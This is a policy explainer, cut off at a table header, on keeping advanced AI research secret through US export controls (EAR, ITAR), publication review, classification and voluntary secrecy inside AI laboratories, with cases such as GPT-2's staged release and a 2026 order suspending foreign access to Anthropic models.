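# Export Controls and Publication Restrictions as a Route to Secrecy in Advanced AI Research

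## Which parts of AI research could be kept secret, and how

Secrecy in artificial intelligence (AI) research means keeping the methods, the finished systems, or the use of those systems from some or all outsiders. The field developed a culture of openness, in which researchers post new results online almost as soon as they have them. In *AI Policy Levers*, a survey of the legal tools that the US government could use on AI, Fischer, Leung and colleagues (2021) considered this openness a serious obstacle to controls on publication. More recently, Barnett and Scher (2025) noted in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that new techniques increasingly go unpublished for business reasons.

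Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley whose staff think AI's present course has a high chance of ending in human extinction. They and others who worry about advanced AI want more secrecy than companies keep for commercial reasons. One proposal is to achieve it through existing law, chiefly US export control, which requires a government licence before certain goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners.

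The worry is mostly about capabilities research, which makes AI systems more able, rather than research that makes them safer, but the two are hard to separate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses this as an example of a technique that a thief would have prized before its publication. The report also credits the technique with improving both the usefulness of language models and their alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. Anyone drafting a rule against publishing capabilities research would have to decide whether it covered the paper that introduced this technique.

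### Insights, weights and access

A developer makes a modern AI model by running a training procedure over a large amount of data on thousands of specialised chips. Secrecy could cover the procedure, the file it produces, or the service the developer runs from that file.

An algorithmic insight is a finding about how to train or run AI systems better, which one person can pass to another in words or code. For example, researchers published a finding in 2022 that developers had been building models too large and training them on too little data, and that on the same budget of computing power they would do better with a smaller model and more data. The exact proportions take only another line or two to state. Had the researchers kept the finding secret, one careless conversation would have been enough to reveal it.

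Some insights are much too bulky to pass on in conversation, such as a custom training pipeline, which can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of twenty experts, found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to guard. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is compact enough that someone could learn it from an overheard phone call. A single insight is also usually held in several places, in code, internal documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who worked on it. The stakes are large because better algorithms alone halved the computing power that a language model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to an estimate cited in the RAND report.

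Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up a finished AI model. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a finished model in his essay series Situational Awareness as "a large file on a computer". The file's size makes it easier to protect. A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills a terabyte, which no employee can memorise. A company can keep the file on a few guarded servers and watch for large outgoing transfers.

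Stolen weights and stolen insights are also useful to a thief in different ways. A thief with the weights can run the model the same day and adapt it, without doing any research. An insight doesn't give him a model, but he can apply it to every model he trains later if he has the chips, data and engineers. A well-equipped rival state may therefore gain more from the insight, while a criminal gang would probably prefer the weights. Someone who has the weights can also work out some of the techniques used to produce them.

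The third thing that could be restricted is access to a running model. Most customers never receive the weights. They send text to a model on the developer's servers and get a reply, so the developer can switch off their access. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, did this on 12 June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it received an order at 5:21 pm to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It disabled both for all customers to ensure it complied. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that access had ended and that a US official had confirmed the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department. An order could not have cut off access in this way if thousands of people had already downloaded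 the weights.

As long as access to a model stays open, a rival can still collect its answers in bulk and train another model on them, a shortcut called distillation. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage says he thinks distillation is hard to prevent without making the product less useful to honest customers.

### Keeping a lead, or slowing everyone down

Some people want secrecy to keep a lead over rival states or criminals. Aschenbrenner has this aim, and complains that American laboratories guard their work so loosely that they are in effect handing it to the Chinese Communist Party. A secrecy rule for this purpose has to restrict access according to who people are. Trusted colleagues at home can still share everything with each other, and capabilities research continues, ideally faster than before.

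Others want to slow capabilities research everywhere, because they expect that nobody, friendly or hostile, would keep control of a system far more intelligent than people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) explains why this aim leads to restrictions on research. AI progress depends on computing power, data and algorithms. If an international agreement capped only the chips, better algorithms would keep increasing what the permitted chips could do, so the cap would become less effective every year. On this view, an insight shared between two engineers in California is as much of a problem as one emailed to Beijing, so a law that restricts only sharing with foreigners would be inadequate.

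Much of the apparent disagreement about secrecy is about which of these aims it should serve. Barnett and Scher rate the dangers of several possible futures. They rate a future in which the US government races ahead on a closely guarded national project as low risk for misuse by criminals but high risk for loss of control. They rate a coordinated worldwide halt as low risk for both. Both are committed advocates of a halt, and many people would rate these futures differently. Still, the same secrecy could prevent misuse by criminals while doing little to prevent loss of control.

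Brundage warns that if a company splits its knowledge into compartments, fewer people look at each research problem and progress may slow. That would be a drawback for someone trying to stay ahead of China, but someone who wants to slow the whole field might welcome it.

Secrecy also complicates the case for a halt, because states would have to check on one another. Barnett and Scher list as an open question whether tight security at AI projects is harmful, since it stops other countries from seeing what those projects are doing. A halt would seem to need secrets that are hidden from other researchers but open to inspectors, which would be hard to arrange.

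### The means, from mildest to strictest

The mildest method is for researchers to choose not to publish a finding, or to share it only with people they trust. The standard precedent comes from physics. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of the legal risks of AI regulation in the US, Mark and Scher (2025) recall that from 1940 on, Leo Szilard and other physicists held back papers that would have helped Germany work towards an atomic bomb. One of those papers reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured the same property incorrectly and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it. Mark and Scher add that the underlying science was already public by then.

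An employer can also set a policy on what its staff may publish and which of them may see what, and enforce it through contracts and computer permissions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give an invented but realistic example in which a researcher who chooses training data needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to different kinds of data. Under a need-to-know policy, she asks her manager, and the team that owns the recipe sends her a summary of the answer without the recipe.

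Under export control, a researcher or company needs a government licence before sending controlled goods, software or knowledge abroad or sharing them with a foreign person. Americans may still share these with each other. Anthropic describes the June 2026 order as an export control directive, so the government has already used this tool to control access to a model.

Mandatory review before publication goes further, because it applies whoever the readers are. An author has to submit a manuscript to an official body, which can demand cuts or refuse permission to publish. The US government has set up similar screening before, in cryptography and biotechnology. Fischer and colleagues expected few AI researchers to take part if review were voluntary. Review only helps keep insights secret, because researchers don't submit model weights to journals. The US patent office can also issue a secrecy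 order, a narrower restriction that forbids an inventor to disclose what is in a patent application.

When the government classifies information, it designates it as secret, restricts it to people who have a security clearance and need the information, and punishes anyone who discloses it without permission. In the scheme that Mark and Scher examine, agencies could classify AI findings, including those made by researchers outside government. The extreme version is the "born secret" doctrine of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain nuclear information is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, without an official having to decide to classify it.

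A ban on the research itself is the strictest step, since milder rules restrict only what researchers may share. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would extend the prohibition to all research that might make AI systems more capable or more efficient to train. Scher explains that the draft's term "restricted research" covers both banned research and controlled research, which may continue under monitoring. These measures can also be combined, as he lists review before publication among the ways to monitor controlled research.

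This order is based on how much the state compels, but more compulsion does not always mean tighter secrecy. At the highest of RAND's five security levels, a company's researchers work in separate shielded buildings and do not know who belongs to the other teams. A firm could adopt many of these measures voluntarily, though RAND doubts that it could manage all of them without government help. Export controls are compulsory, but by themselves they do not require any such separation between two American colleagues.

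Governments have so far mostly used the milder restrictions. In March 2021, Fischer and colleagues ranked the US government's tools by how likely it was to use them on AI for national security reasons. Export controls were already in use, and they thought more were likely. They rated review before publication as unlikely and a born-secret rule for AI as the least likely, but both ratings assumed that security concerns would not rise substantially. An order that takes two commercial models offline within about a day suggests that those concerns have risen.

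### Four views and what divides them

Supporters of legal restriction want to use existing law, mainly export controls, to limit what AI researchers may share or publish. Supporters of voluntary norms would leave it to researchers and companies to withhold and protect dangerous findings. Supporters of a full secrecy regime think neither is enough, and want a system that restricts sharing at home and abroad, vets people, guards against theft and detects violations. Supporters of open publication want researchers to keep publishing, because they expect the harm from lost scrutiny and slower science to outweigh the gain in safety.

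Mark and Scher conclude that if the government used classification to stop AI researchers from publishing, judges would treat it as a prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication, which US courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. Mark and Scher also think the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech probably protects algorithms but probably doesn't protect weights, so algorithms, which leak most easily, may also be the hardest to restrict by law.

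People also disagree about whether earlier restrictions on research, especially in nuclear physics and cryptography, delayed any important rival, and about what harm they did. Another dispute is whether anyone can keep an algorithmic insight secret for long. RAND's researchers call the problem hard but not intractable. Brundage points out that staff constantly move between companies and take what they know with them.

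The newest evidence is the government's order of June 2026, which stopped access to two finished models. Anthropic obeyed it while disputing the grounds. It is less clear whether the order is useful evidence about keeping ideas secret, because it restricted the use of the models but not the methods behind them.

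## The case for export control, and what the law leaves free to publish

In *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Demaree (2022) asked why bloggers who knew the arguments about dangerous AI so seldom wrote about them. One reader answered by citing the journalist Matthew Yglesias, who had complained that the people warning about AI lacked "smart, tractable policy ideas". A commenter replied in the same discussion that the easiest option was to put the right types of capabilities research on the United States Munitions List, the State Department's list of military items covered by the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR).

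The commenter expected a listing to hinder capabilities research, because the ITAR are "mind-bogglingly burdensome to comply with", and to make it illegal to share parts of that research publicly. The commenter admitted that this fell short of the secrecy that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wanted, but called it a big step in that direction.

The comment is only a few lines long and doesn't specify which types of research are the right ones. This is a large gap because capabilities research is hard to separate from safety research.

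One argument for the proposal is that the law already exists. Congress gave the President power over arms exports in the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, and over exports of goods with both civil and military uses in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The State and Commerce departments already employ licensing officers, and federal agents investigate violations. The State Department can add an item to the Munitions List by regulation, without a vote in Congress, if it judges that the item gives a critical military or intelligence advantage and the Defense Department agrees. The 1976 Act bars courts from reviewing the choice of items, though people can still challenge the rules on constitutional grounds.

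Export control also binds people who don't want to cooperate. A norm against publishing works only if every laboratory with the same finding withholds it, and the first to publish gets the credit for the discovery. Under either Act, each wilful violation carries up to twenty years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million.

Export controls have a further attraction for those who want to slow the whole field, because requiring a lawyer to clear every exchange with a foreign colleague would delay research even if the findings eventually leaked. But the burden would fall unevenly. A laboratory with many foreign staff would have to apply for licences or keep those people away from the controlled work, while a team of American citizens could go on sharing everything with each other without delay. The controls also wouldn't slow laboratories in China when they worked on their own discoveries.

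### What counts as an export

AI is a civilian technology with military uses, so by default it falls under the milder of the two sets of rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), run by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover nearly everything inside the United States, as well as American goods, software and technology anywhere in the world.

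Under the EAR, "technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use an item, whether it is in a manual, a diagram or a conversation. Florida International University's guide *Controlled Information & Fundamental Research* gives financial statements and marketing material as examples of information that export controls don't cover, however secret it is. The EAR can therefore cover an AI company's training recipe, which is information for developing a model, but not its revenue forecast.

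An item can be subject to the EAR without needing an export licence. BIS publishes a Commerce Control List, on which each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) and a set of destinations for which exporters need a licence. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list goes into a residual class called EAR99. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most places without a licence. The main exceptions are embargoed countries, certain military and weapons uses, and the foreign organisations on BIS's Entity List, which the US government regards as security risks. A secret training method that BIS has not listed is classed as EAR99.

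The definition in BIS's *Export* includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, so an export doesn't have to cross a border. The law treats this "deemed export" as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. BIS's *Release* covers letting a foreign person see something that reveals the technology, or hear or read about it in an exchange, such as a conversation at a whiteboard. Giving someone the password to files containing the technology can also require a licence if it causes a release.

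BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees. The deemed export rule therefore covers a Chinese engineer on a work visa but not one with a green card. AI laboratories hire from all over the world, so a listing would affect their internal meetings as much as their foreign business.

### Publishing under the EAR

The EAR's broad definitions come with equally broad exclusions for open science. Under section 734.7, unclassified technology or software is no longer subject to the EAR once someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further spread. eCFR's *Published*, the text in force in August 2026, lists several ways to do this, including public libraries, subscriptions open to anyone, open conferences and public websites.

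It also protects sharing before publication. An author can send a manuscript, a dataset or an algorithm to foreign co-authors, to editors and reviewers, or to conference organisers, provided she intends the information to become public if they accept it. The section does not require her to ask the government first.

The information does have to be available to the public. Official questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), which BIS has since replaced, covered the case of an author who wanted to send a doctoral thesis to a colleague overseas. If the thesis was not readily available in the university library, it was not public, and the author might need a licence to send it unless the work counted as fundamental research.

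This second exclusion, in section 734.8, covers unpublished results. It applies to technology that arises from the kind of research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must intend to publish and must not have accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exclusion lets foreign students work on a project from its first day, rather than only after the paper appears. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* add that research meant for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

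Companies can use the exclusion too. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs*, a page for research administrators, notes that under the EAR fundamental research may take place outside universities. BIS has confirmed that a joint project with an institution on the Entity List is not subject to that list's licensing requirements, as long as the collaboration stays within fundamental research. However, the exclusion covers only the results of research, so any controlled technology that a company gives a university team to work with remains controlled.

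Researchers can lose the exclusion by agreeing to restrictions on their research. Once a researcher, institution or company decides to treat results as restricted or proprietary, those results become subject to the EAR. A university can still hold a paper briefly to protect a patent, and a sponsor can check that the paper doesn't accidentally disclose the sponsor's confidential data, without affecting the exclusion. But Research Foundation for SUNY's *Export Control Exclusions and Exceptions* warns that a sponsor's right to approve or refuse publication may void the exclusion, as may limits on who can see the research. Berkeley Lab tells its scientists not to accept restrictions on the citizenship of the research team. Results can qualify again once all restrictions on publishing them have expired or been removed.

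This is awkward for a company with a committee that checks draft papers for dangerous capabilities and can refuse to release them. None of the permitted kinds of review seems to cover such a committee. On a plain reading of section 734.8, the researchers are not free to publish until the committee agrees, so their results are subject to the EAR until then. The regulations are less strict for a company that volunteers its papers for review by the US government, since BIS treats that research as intended for publication once the company releases it in line with the review.

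Export law's distinction between published and withheld findings makes little practical difference while training methods are classed as EAR99. If BIS listed them, a laboratory that withheld a finding would need licences before its foreign staff could discuss it. Publishing the finding would remove that requirement, so a control meant to encourage secrecy would give researchers a reason to publish.

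The exclusion reflects a Cold War policy. On 21 September 1985, after a dispute about Soviet access to American science, the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). It established that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted to the maximum extent possible. *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, quotes the directive's provision on exceptions. If national security requires control over federally funded fundamental research at universities, the government is to classify it. Agencies may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified research of this kind, except as US statutes provide. Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, confirmed in November 2001 that the directive still applied.

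NSDD-189 gives little protection to the AI research that worries people most. Its definition, quoted by Oklahoma State University, separates fundamental research from proprietary research and from industrial development and production. A secret training run that a company funds itself falls into these other categories. The directive is also only a presidential policy, so a later president could replace it, and its exception for applicable statutes leaves room for export control law.

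Some files stay under control even after publication. Encryption software can remain subject to the EAR when anyone can download it, unless its source code is public and meets further conditions. BIS notes that a printed book containing encryption source code is not subject to the EAR, but the same code in electronic form may be. Since 2020, the EAR have also covered files posted online that a computer-controlled machine can use directly to produce a gun or its frame.

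These exceptions show that BIS can restrict something the public already has, and it could add a similar exception for model weights or ready-to-run training code. But both existing exceptions mainly concern functional electronic files. They do not cover an ordinary paper explaining how encryption works or how to make a gun. An exception for papers about training methods would go much further, and would invite the free-speech challenges that earlier controls on code faced in court.

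### Why the Munitions List would be stricter

The ITAR calls the information it controls "technical data", meaning what someone needs to design, make, operate or repair a military item. New Mexico Consortium's *Export Control Definitions* lists the main exclusions, which include information in the public domain, general descriptions of systems, and scientific, mathematical or engineering principles that schools and universities commonly teach. The last exclusion could cause a lot of argument, because a rule for balancing a model's size against its training data might pass as either a mathematical principle or design information for a listed model.

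The ITAR defines the public domain more narrowly and in rather old-fashioned terms. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* section lists newsstands, bookstores and second-class mail among the accepted routes. An open conference counts only if it takes place in the United States. The section has no provision for sending a manuscript to a foreign reviewer and does not mention the internet. A website posting would most naturally fall under a clause on public release "in any form", but that clause applies only after the responsible government agency has approved the release.

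Research counts as fundamental only if it is done at an accredited institution of higher learning in the United States, so research at OpenAI or Anthropic could not qualify, even if the company intended to publish all of it. University researchers are better off, but the University of South Florida warns that their unpublished results may not count as public domain until an agency approves unlimited release.

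It is less clear what happens if a company researcher publishes technical data without asking for approval. Most of the routes in the section don't mention approval, so she could argue that publishing a magazine article is enough to put the information into the public domain. In June 2015 the State Department proposed to rule this argument out by excluding technical data released without authorisation from the department, the Defense Department's security review office or another official with the power to give it. The department said this stated more explicitly what the law already required. The proposal drew heavy criticism, and the department left it out when it finalised other definitions in 2016.

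BIS finished its half of the reform with *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), which gave the EAR's two exclusions most of their present wording and did not require approval. A company researcher who wants to post a paper therefore has a clear answer under the EAR. Under the ITAR the answer is still disputed, and the State Department can refer her for prosecution, so most companies would probably ask permission.

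The ITAR are also stricter in other ways. The State Department's standing policy is to refuse licences for China. Under the ITAR, a release to a foreign person counts as an export to every country where that person holds or has ever held citizenship, whereas under the EAR only the most recent citizenship counts. Teaching can also need approval. The New Mexico Consortium points out that the EAR exclude what a university teaches in its catalogue courses, but that instruction about items on the Munitions List is a defence service, which the ITAR regulate.

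The commenter's claim that the ITAR make it illegal to share some research publicly is therefore roughly right for companies and mostly wrong for universities. That may be enough for secrecy, since companies do most of the research on the largest models. But a professor who independently found the same method could usually publish it.

European Union law uses a different test, based on the purpose of the research. Regulation 2021/821, which governs exports of dual-use items, exempts technology in the public domain and "basic scientific research". It defines the latter as work to acquire knowledge of fundamental principles that is not primarily directed at a practical aim. A method for training models more cheaply might well fail this test, although in America it would qualify as fundamental research if the researchers meant to publish it.

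European authorities have also sometimes treated publishing as an export. In 2012 the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get a licence before he sent a paper on bird flu to the American journal *Science*. But the EU has no general rule on deemed exports, so a laboratory in Paris can usually discuss a controlled method with its foreign staff without a licence.

### How the government adds a control

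The standard route under the EAR is section 1758 of the 2018 Act, which requires an interagency process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Officials must consider whether other countries are developing the technology, whether a control would stop it spreading, and how the control would affect American development. They must also invite public comment. BIS then sets the control, which must require a licence for exports to at least those countries under a US embargo. Arms embargoes count, so China is included. In a law review article, Cremean (2026) concludes that economic considerations restrain the Act's focus on emerging technologies.

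BIS began the process in November 2018 with a call for comments that named AI and machine learning among fourteen broad fields. Fischer and colleagues found that by March 2021, the Commerce Department had imposed new controls on only a very small number of emerging technologies.

The Act also directs the State Department to seek matching controls from other countries. The policy scholar Evans, in *Advice to the US Dept of Commerce*, a response to the 2018 call, warned that up to four years could pass between identifying a technology and harmonising the rules abroad. He recommended listing only the narrow band of technology that the United States could be sure of having to itself for that long. Few findings about how to train AI would meet this standard. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, the same result will need one sixty-fourth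 as much after four years.

BIS can act faster than this, because nothing stops it from controlling a technology before US allies do. Its 0Y521 series is a set of temporary entries for items it wants to control while it decides on a permanent classification. In January 2020 it used the series for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images, with a licence requirement for every country except Canada. BIS can also impose a licence requirement by informing a company directly, without rewriting the list. For certain foreign-made items, it can give this notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days.

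To add capabilities research to the Munitions List, the State Department would normally amend one of the list's categories. It can also place an item in Category XXI, a catch-all, until it has rewritten the proper category. Writing the entry would be harder than choosing the category. The list consists mainly of articles, such as missiles and warships, and it controls technical data through their connection to an article. To cover capabilities research, officials would probably have to list a kind of model, such as any above a certain amount of training, and then control the information needed to develop it. Developers of models below that threshold may need the same information, so someone would have to decide which findings belonged to the listed models.

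### One training method under three sets of rules

Suppose an engineer at a company in San Francisco finds that feeding data to a model in a different order halves the cost of training it. She might email the method to a friend at a start-up in Shanghai, or explain it in the office to a Chinese colleague on a work visa. With her employer's consent, she might post a paper about it on arXiv, a public website where researchers share papers. Or the company might keep it as a trade secret. The table assumes that the start-up is not on the Entity List, that nobody intends a prohibited use, and that a listing under the EAR would require a licence for China.

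| What happens to the method | EAR, method not listed | EAR, method listed | ITAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| She emails it to Shanghai | No licence needed | Licence needed, unless she is sending a manuscript for publication to a co-author or reviewer | Licence needed, and the State Department's policy is to refuse |
| She explains it to the colleague in the office | No licence needed | Licence needed for a deemed export, unless it is fundamental research | Licence needed |
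| She posts it on arXiv | Free | Free, and the method then leaves the EAR's scope | Approval needed first, on the State Department's view of the law |
| The company keeps it secret | Lawful, and the method is in the EAR99 class | Lawful, but Chinese staff need a licence to see it | Lawful, but all foreign staff need approval to see it |

The strangest result, in the middle column, is that the engineer may be committing a crime if she tells one friend in Shanghai, but not if she publishes the method to the whole world, including that friend. Once the paper is online, she can email the link to anyone and discuss it with everyone in the office. A listing under the EAR would therefore work best on methods the company already wanted to keep secret, and would hardly affect the ones it wanted to publish.

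Under the ITAR, a researcher at a company cannot easily avoid the controls by posting a paper on arXiv. At a university, the same paper would usually be free to publish as fundamental research if its authors had accepted no restrictions.

In all of these cases, export control still allows her to share the method with an American at a rival company in the United States and to use it immediately to train a more capable model.

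### The control on model weights

The government once wrote an entry for advanced AI models. On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, BIS issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which combined new limits on chip exports with a control on model weights, ECCN 4E091. The "4" stands for computers and the "E" for technology, so BIS classed weights as information rather than software. According to a summary on Mondaq, the entry covered models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. BIS believed no existing model met its criteria but expected the most advanced models to meet them soon.

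An exporter would have needed a licence to send the weights to any country. A licence exception would have covered many transfers to companies from a group of allied countries, and BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to most applications for other destinations. Permanent regular employees of companies based in the allied group could have seen the weights without a deemed-export licence. The control would also have covered weights trained abroad on chips or servers subject to the EAR.

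The entry exempted any model whose weights were already public. It also exempted closed models built from public weights, as long as the extra training stayed below 10^25 operations or 10 per cent of the total, whichever was higher. Finally, it exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the public model that had used the most. If one company, in any country, had published the weights of a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the control would no longer have covered a competitor's secret model trained with 2 × 10^26.

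The entry also did little to restrict methods. According to Mondaq, it did not necessarily cover a model's architecture or supporting code. Someone who found a way to reach the same performance with half the training could have published it, and a model trained that way might have stayed below the threshold.

No company ever had to comply with the control. In May 2025, days before most of the framework's compliance deadlines, BIS announced that it would not enforce it. The entry stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. So when the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it already had a control on model weights that it had chosen not to enforce.

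BIS finally removed the entry in an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review (2026) reports that the rule rescinded the whole diffusion framework, including its country tiers, but kept more targeted controls on advanced chips. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that the special rule for weights trained abroad was also rescinded.

BIS replaced the framework with a rule on remote computing. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or certain other countries. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also covers a data centre whose customer is from a third country but is training models for such a company. This could make it harder for a Chinese laboratory to use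 a training method it has read about, but it doesn't stop anyone from publishing the method.

BIS never enforced ECCN 4E091, so we can't learn from it whether controls on weights would slow anyone down. It does show what officials thought worth controlling when they were free to design an AI control. They chose the weights of trained models, and they exempted weights that had been made public.

### Pressure on the exclusion in 2026

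In March 2026 Mayer Brown advised universities that recent government actions suggest the exclusion for fundamental research could narrow where a project or collaborator presents a high security risk. The firm traces the change to a January 2021 presidential memorandum that aimed to protect American research from misappropriation while keeping it open, and that the Biden administration then implemented. It says the idea behind NSDD-189, that openness at American universities is a strategic advantage, is under pressure in Washington.

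The most direct proposal is the Protecting American Research and Talent Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in September 2025. It would deny universities federal money for fundamental research with certain foreign institutions, including any university in China that supports the country's military research. The exclusion now allows such collaborations, even with institutions on the Entity List.

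A draft amendment to the annual defence bill would have gone further, by making universities track some researchers after they left their jobs and report any later work for foreign entities of concern. It would have applied to those who had worked on Pentagon-funded research relating to items under dual-use export control. Congress didn't adopt it.

Most of these measures work through federal funding, which the government has long been able to use this way. Fischer and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the government could, consistently with NSDD-189, require prepublication review of AI research it funds. The EAR already provide for such review. When a federal grant carries specific security controls, such as a government right to withhold permission to publish, the results count as fundamental research only after the researchers have satisfied those controls and are free to publish.

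The bill and the failed amendment both target research collaboration, especially between American and Chinese universities. Neither would rewrite section 734.8 or require a licence to post a paper. A professor without federal funding, or an AI company that pays for its own research, could carry on as before.

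## Voluntary secrecy inside AI laboratories

An AI company that pays for its own research is free to keep it secret, and most of the secrecy in the field today comes from companies' decisions. Supporters of voluntary norms think companies and researchers should decide what to keep secret. An engineer who finds a cheaper way to train a model knows about it before any official does. She can ask her colleagues that same afternoon not to share it, without having to show that the method fits an entry on a control list.

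Withholding a finding by mistake is also easy to correct. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a laboratory can always publish later, but can't take back what it has already published. This favours waiting when nobody knows how dangerous a finding is. A company can wait a month on a hunch, whereas a government that wanted to forbid publication for that long would need a legal basis and might have to defend it in court.

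Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of one of the models in the June order, in April 2026 without needing an export rule to do so. According to iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, the company's security team found that the model could discover and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of partner companies so they could look for weaknesses in their own software before hackers did.

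### Deciding what to publish

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general. "Alignment capabilities" research develops training methods that make models more helpful, honest and harmless, and "alignment science" tests whether those methods work. Anthropic generally doesn't publish the capabilities research, because it does "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress".

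Anthropic puts reinforcement learning from human feedback in the second group, while acknowledging that people in the field often debate whether this was really safety research. It therefore faces the same problem of definition as someone drafting a law, but it can decide paper by paper and change its mind. The drawback is that outsiders have no say in these decisions.

Wasil and colleagues propose a more formal procedure. Each laboratory would set up a Catastrophic Risk Review Board, with members from its safety and security teams, and would complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing a finding or sharing a model. The laboratory would store findings in private repositories with time stamps. These could let researchers prove they had an idea first, which would help because credit is one of the main reasons scientists publish.

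Google DeepMind has made its procedure for publishing research stricter, though the details come from press reports, not the company. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) recounts that seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times in April 2025 about tighter vetting and more bureaucracy, meant to protect the company's competitive edge. According to the Financial Times excerpts in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind waits six months before it releases "strategic" papers on generative AI, and researchers often have to persuade several members of staff that a paper is worth publishing. One current researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now.

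At the rate RAND cites, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by about 40 per cent in six months. Google's six-month embargo therefore gives it a useful head start on its own findings, but everyone else can still read them once the embargo ends.

Other companies have also become more secretive. According to Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the most advanced models are now the least transparent, and that their developers disclose little about how they trained them.

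### MIRI's silence and the release of GPT-2

MIRI adopted a much broader policy in November 2018, making its new research nondisclosed by default. Results stayed inside the organisation unless someone decided to release them. One aim was to let researchers think about how to build a controllable AI without worrying whether each idea might also help someone build an uncontrollable one.

MIRI was about as well suited to voluntary secrecy as an organisation can be, because it was a small nonprofit with nothing to sell and its staff shared the worry behind the policy. It published little of the research. At the end of 2020 its leaders announced that this research programme had largely failed, and Barnett and Scher date the institute's shift towards policy and communications to mid-2023. Outsiders couldn't check the work or build on it, so it is hard to know whether secrecy contributed to the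 failure. It is also hard to know whether secrecy prevented any harm.

OpenAI used a narrower form of secrecy for GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. It worried that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text, so it published only a small version, with 124 million weights, and held back the full one, with 1.5 billion. It released intermediate versions in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This approach, called staged release, gives researchers time to study each version before a stronger one comes out.

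But OpenAI had published a paper describing the model on the day of the announcement. In August two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with roughly $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The staged release restricted the weights but not the method, which was enough for others to reproduce the model on a modest budget. GPT-2 also turned out to be fairly harmless, so the episode is weak evidence about how staged release would work for a dangerous model.

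OpenAI withheld more about its later models. With GPT-3 in 2020, it again published a paper but sold access to the model instead of releasing the weights. Wasil and colleagues think GPT-3's release still sped up the spread of similar models, through publicity and the algorithmic insights it revealed. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method, citing competition and safety.

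Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are now debating whether to keep new models for internal use only, according to a November 2026 Axios report based on more than two dozen sources and summarised in Інше ТВ's *Біда. Розробники ШІ вже не знають, як його контролювати* (2026). Both companies reportedly have models far more powerful than any they have released. Some think the companies should stop training new models altogether.

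Restricting a model to internal use would keep it away from criminals, but the company could still use it, including for capabilities research. Unreleased models also caused some of the most shocking security incidents of 2026, according to the same report, including the break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Keeping a model inside the company would therefore do little to reassure someone who fears loss of control.

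### Guarding what a company keeps

Withholding a paper achieves little if a rival can steal the contents. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels, each matched to a stronger kind of attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to algorithmic insights, using the same five kinds of attacker. The table lists the attacker each level should stop, that attacker's budget for a single operation, and some of the measures a company would add to protect its insights. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it.

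| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's resources | Some added measures for insights |
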